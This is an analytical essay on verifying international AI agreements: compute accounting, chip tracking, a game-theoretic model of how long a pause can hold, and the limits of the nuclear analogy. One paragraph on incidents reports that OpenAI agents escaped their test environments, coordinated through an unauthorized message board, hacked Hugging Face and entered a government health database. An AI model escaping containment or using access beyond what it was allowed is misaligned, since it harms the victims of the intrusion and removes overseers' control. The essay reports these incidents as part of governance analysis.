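| Notification of AI incidents | Whether the other side has kept a serious incident quiet | Attacks on its own systems, company disclosures and press reports | Security weaknesses and the abilities of unreleased models |
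| A limit on large training runs | How many advanced chips the other side has, where they are and what they are doing | Large data centres and some chip sales | Models, code, customers' data and the location of the chips |

Human control is the hardest of the three to check. From a distance, a drone that a person steers can look the same as one that picks its own targets, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. INF inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent test, because experts cannot yet measure a system and agree on whether it will behave dangerously. Research into the inner workings of AI models does not yet make this possible either.

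Even with access to a command system, inspectors might not be able to tell whether a human has meaningful control over its decisions. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American plan to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces, with AI sorting incoming information to speed up decisions. One of the plan's priorities is to include nuclear command and communications. If software selects a target and gives an officer ten seconds to approve it, a human is formally in control. An inspector could confirm that the officer's approval is required, but not that the officer has enough time to consider the target and reject it.

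Incidents are easier to discover when they cross a border, because the victim can report them. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) gives two examples. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. According to a UN scientific panel, they had first escaped their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorized message board. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database.

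An incident that stays inside a laboratory harms no one outside it, so a rival could find out about it only by reading the laboratory's records, which would reveal far more than a warning would. Governments could probably accept this gap, because a warning channel is still useful if some incidents go unreported. A limit on training is riskier, since one side can end up much worse off if the other secretly ignores it.

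### Counting chips and checking what they do

Most proposals for verifying a training limit concentrate on compute, the chips and computing work used to train and run AI models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They divide the task into four questions:

- Did the computing work that a developer declared really produce the model it declared?
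- Does that model comply with the rules, for example by passing an agreed safety test?
- Does the declared work account for all the computing in known data centres?
- Does anyone have hidden data centres, or scattered chips that could work together?

The last two questions resemble the 1962 dispute over retained arms. If inspectors watch 100,000 chips and see no forbidden training, they still cannot rule out it happening on undeclared chips. They need a reliable count of all chips, as McCloy told Khrushchev they would for missiles.

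Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would get that total by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, while a data centre may be hard to find and developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. Their approach has four main steps:

1. Each government declares its chips and data centres, and inspectors check the declarations against visits or factory output.
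2. Inspectors count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure none leave.
3. The parties exclude sites that could not contribute to a large training run.
4. The remaining sites keep a register of their work, which inspectors check for missing computing time.

The fourth step, which researchers call compute accounting, compares the computing time a data centre's chips could supply with the time inspectors can account for. For example, 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 6.5 million of those hours, 0.7 million remain unexplained, too few for a forbidden training run that needs 20 million. But 40 such data centres with the same gap would have 28 million unexplained hours between them, enough for the forbidden run if they could work together. This is why Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to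 monitor fairly small sites as well.

Inspectors also need to know that the register is accurate. They could repeat a sample of the declared work on other computers and compare the results, but both governments would have to trust that those computers would not leak the code or data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes another method, in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be doing undeclared work. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

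A simpler option is to limit communication between groups of chips. Training a large model across many groups requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, but a group needs very little outside communication to answer users' questions in text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a slow connection to everything else. The group could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would have to examine the cables and equipment, but would not need to see any code.

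### What is ready and what needs research

Baker and colleagues describe six methods, or "layers", that could each provide separate evidence of compliance. Their assessment draws on published research and 18 expert interviews.

| Method | How it would work | State of readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of their own work | Some features are common, but a determined government could probably defeat them |
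| Taps on data links | Devices that both sides have examined compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | Needs new analysis methods and suitable devices |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show whether the declared work explains all the activity | Needs better models of how much power each task uses, and tamper-proof equipment |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a confidential channel | Ready to set up, with uncertain results |
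| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and familiar, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Each side uses its own spies and interception | Already available, but hard for others to confirm |

Physical inspections could begin immediately. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one version of a secure device to monitor existing chips could be ready in less than two years, but most of the methods they examined would need years of research. They still think governments could verify many agreements soon if they gave inspectors enough access, because on-site inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

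That solution is politically difficult. Current methods depend on letting foreigners into data centres, questioning engineers or spying. Devices that might confirm compliance without revealing a company's models need more research. A government that wanted an agreement quickly would therefore have to expose more than if it waited for better equipment. Relying on whistleblowers would pose little technical difficulty, but an engineer would have to be willing to report a secret national project for a rival's benefit.

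Fujimoto and Benz's more pessimistic judgement in 2026 is compatible with these findings because they ask whether anyone can detect harmful behaviour in a military AI system, which is harder than counting chips. Even a perfect count would not show that a limit was worth having. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might prove a model used less computing than permitted without proving that it was safe. Developers can also improve a model after the main training run, so a limit on that run could miss part of the danger.

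### How long a pause could last

Verification also has to be fast enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between two countries, one of which starts six months ahead. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less and less to copy as it got closer.

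Under an agreement, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research. Their computing capacity still doubles every six months. Gan assumes diminishing returns from extra computing, so research capacity doubles every year. A breakout late in the pause would therefore be faster than one at the beginning, even though the gap between the two countries' models had not changed.

Gan then gives each country four possible payoffs. The units are arbitrary, and only their relative size matters.

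| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It breaks out and the rival fails to respond in time | 3.2 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival breaks out | 0.6 |

If the rival discovers a breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries end up in a race. Cheating therefore yields 1.0 if it is discovered in time and 3.2 if it is not, while compliance yields a certain 2.5. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of discovery in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent.

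While one side is cheating, monitoring detects it at random, on average *m* times a month. The chance of at least one detection within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For this to reach 32 per cent, *m* has to be at least 0.383 / *w*, so halving the time available doubles the monitoring required. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. A pause gives each country 1.5 more than a race does, so neither will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than that.

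| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Less than the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The burden of inspections equals the benefit in month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the two countries would rather race than accept inspections.

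Small changes in the assumptions can move this date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
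| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous. Gan models this by lowering the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which makes cooperation worth more and cheating less tempting. Unlike the other figures, the 31.8 months for cheaper monitoring marks the point where the model stops applying. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 it would end before a cheat could catch up.

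A pause is harder to sustain between more equal rivals. If the follower had as much computing capacity as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. That is too soon for an agreement to begin at the original monitoring cost. If the cost were halved, an agreement could begin as long as the follower was at least 3.45 months from catching up.

### What the model assumes and leaves out

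Gan describes the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts. Comparing the dates is more useful, and it suggests that a cheaper inspection method could matter as much as a large technological lead.

The example also sets a low standard for inspection. A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter a government that weighs the average result, but a breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. If a government insisted on at least an even chance of discovering a breakout in time, *m* would have to be ln 2 / 12, or about 0.058, on the first day of the pause. Monitoring would then cost 1.56, already more than the gain of 1.5. A cautious defence ministry might therefore reject an agreement that works in the example.

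Another assumption is that being overtaken, even briefly, ruins the leader's position. In the same example, if the follower broke out at the beginning and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpassed human scientists in every field. The follower's temporary lead would matter only if the follower could use it in the meantime, perhaps for a cyberattack. Gan also holds constant the time the follower has to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that time shrinks too, the pause may last only 12.4 months.

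The result depends on how dangerous a race would be. Gan's underlying scenario puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent when one country develops AI at full speed. At that risk, the leader would at first rather wait than restart a race, so its threat to respond would not be credible. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, and a pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At 25 per cent, the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

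Gan counts the money and effort spent on monitoring but leaves out the security a country loses by being transparent, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. If we extend Gan's example so that each country also loses 0.3 units because inspectors learn something useful about it, the gain available to cover monitoring falls from 1.5 to 1.2. The pause then requires that the follower need at least 8.6 months to catch up, and it can hold only until about month 12 instead of month 18.9. If the loss grew with the amount of monitoring, it would act like a higher price for inspections, and Gan's example fails completely when that price doubles.

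The model assumes that computing capacity will grow, which negotiators could try to prevent. If an agreement also stopped both countries from adding chips, the catch-up time in the model would stay constant. But both governments would be giving up new chips for hospitals, businesses and ordinary research. They would also need to inspect chip factories, which might make the agreement harder to accept.

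### Narrow bans or a large agreement first

Amodei's proposal to the UN Security Council began with narrow promises, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and left verification until later. A global alert system would come last, according to Roytburg. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* that Amodei's two main concerns were misuse, such as making biological weapons, and models their developers could no longer control.

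A ban on AI-made biological weapons should be easy to accept, since the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits such weapons. But that treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. A similar promise about AI would be most useful if it gave governments a reason to develop common tests, for example of whether a model will help someone grow a dangerous virus. Governments could run these tests on publicly available models without entering a laboratory, but they could not test each other's secret military models.

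Washington and Beijing have started with a channel for incidents, which comes toward the end of Amodei's list and gives them no practice in verification.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a much larger agreement called "Plan A". Gan summarizes its timetable:

- In 2029 the United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence.
- In 2035 they pause frontier development when AI reaches the level of top human experts.
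- In 2040 they restart it.

During the pause, each country declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers may train models only in audited clusters of computers, and both countries make their research transparent. The six years between the agreement and the pause could give engineers time to finish the tools that Baker and colleagues consider unready.

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, much longer than any of the periods in Gan's example. The plan therefore needs a way to deal with faster breakouts, though this does not prove that it would fail, because Gan studies a 36-month pause that begins at an earlier stage of AI development. Gan suggests inspections that become stricter over time, or an earlier restart. The demand for transparent research may be a greater obstacle, since it would expose the work that each government most wants to protect.

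Governments could sign Amodei's narrow bans and never move on to verification, as they did with biological weapons. Plan A would instead require them to agree on a distant pause before they knew how well inspections worked or which country would be ahead in 2035. Once they found out, either country could decide that the bargain no longer suited it.

They could reduce both risks by testing verification before agreeing on a limit. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, including voluntary ones by companies, and exercises in which experts try to defeat the inspections. The United States and China might begin with a few commercial data centres that do no military work. Each would learn what inspectors could see without having to slow its AI programme. This would resemble the light early inspection that Finkelstein favoured in 1962.

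If computing capacity doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, today's chips will provide only about 6 per cent of the total in two years, so starting to count chips early would leave only a small share of future capacity untracked. In nuclear disarmament, by contrast, a hidden missile became more important as the total fell. Old chips could still be dangerous during a long pause, however, because a secret project would need only enough of them to pass a frontier that had stopped advancing.

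### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

Many of these proposals borrow from nuclear arms control. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 studies that do so and lists the main objections: private companies develop AI, software is hard to detect, the technology changes quickly, and it has many civilian uses.

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, so they could promise to limit their own programmes. An American president who wanted to limit AI would have to restrain companies that compete with one another and may not share the government's priorities. But Belfield argues that only five to ten companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and that governments could refuse chips to any that broke the rules. International inspectors already visit private nuclear and chemical plants. Some developers have asked governments to act. In Reuters'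 *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman argues that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Companies may want rules that suit them, though. Roytburg notes that a few rich firms could meet demanding safety requirements more easily than smaller competitors.

A more serious difference is that a trained model, unlike a warhead, can be copied as a file, so someone who steals it can run it elsewhere. Supporters of chip controls answer that building a new frontier model still takes large, expensive data centres. Belfield adds that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each item on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This answer works well for limits on training but poorly for limits on use, because once a dangerous model has spread, inspectors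 would have to watch everyone with enough chips to run it. Scher and Thiergart therefore want strong security to keep the model inside a data centre that inspectors can monitor.

Nuclear weapons also changed slowly enough for negotiators to keep up. SALT II took seven years to negotiate, and several generations of AI models might appear in that time. An agreement could let a technical committee adjust the limits, and Belfield expects any threshold for computing power to rise over time. But better algorithms may let developers build a dangerous model with fewer chips. Belfield acknowledges that such algorithms, or progress in training models across scattered sites, would weaken the case for controlling compute.

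Nuclear technology also had civilian value, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed countries to build power stations if they accepted safeguards. AI is useful in far more places, so a broad restriction would be more burdensome and affect more people. The proposals try to limit this burden by covering only the largest computing projects, but it would grow if inspectors had to monitor small data centres.

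Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear arms control can be useful even where the technologies differ. Negotiators can still learn what to change from a nuclear policy that would not work for AI. Fujimoto and Benz also use the comparison because nuclear arms control is the longest record of hostile great powers verifying one another's promises. These are good reasons to study the history, but they don't show that a similar institution would work for AI.

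Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" face a political problem. The United States and the Soviet Union could support thorough inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because the treaty exempted them from those inspections. An agreement to limit frontier AI would have to place inspectors in the United States and China, even though these two countries have the most to hide from each other.

Belfield also proposes an equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for chips, under which countries without approved AI rules could not import the most advanced chips. This might slow the spread of frontier AI to other countries, but Beijing could see it as a permanent version of American export controls. The Baruch Plan of 1946 offers this lesson, according to one of the studies that Hatz reviews. The plan was an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority,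 and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. According to the same study, the superpowers could agree on non-proliferation only after each had become vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.
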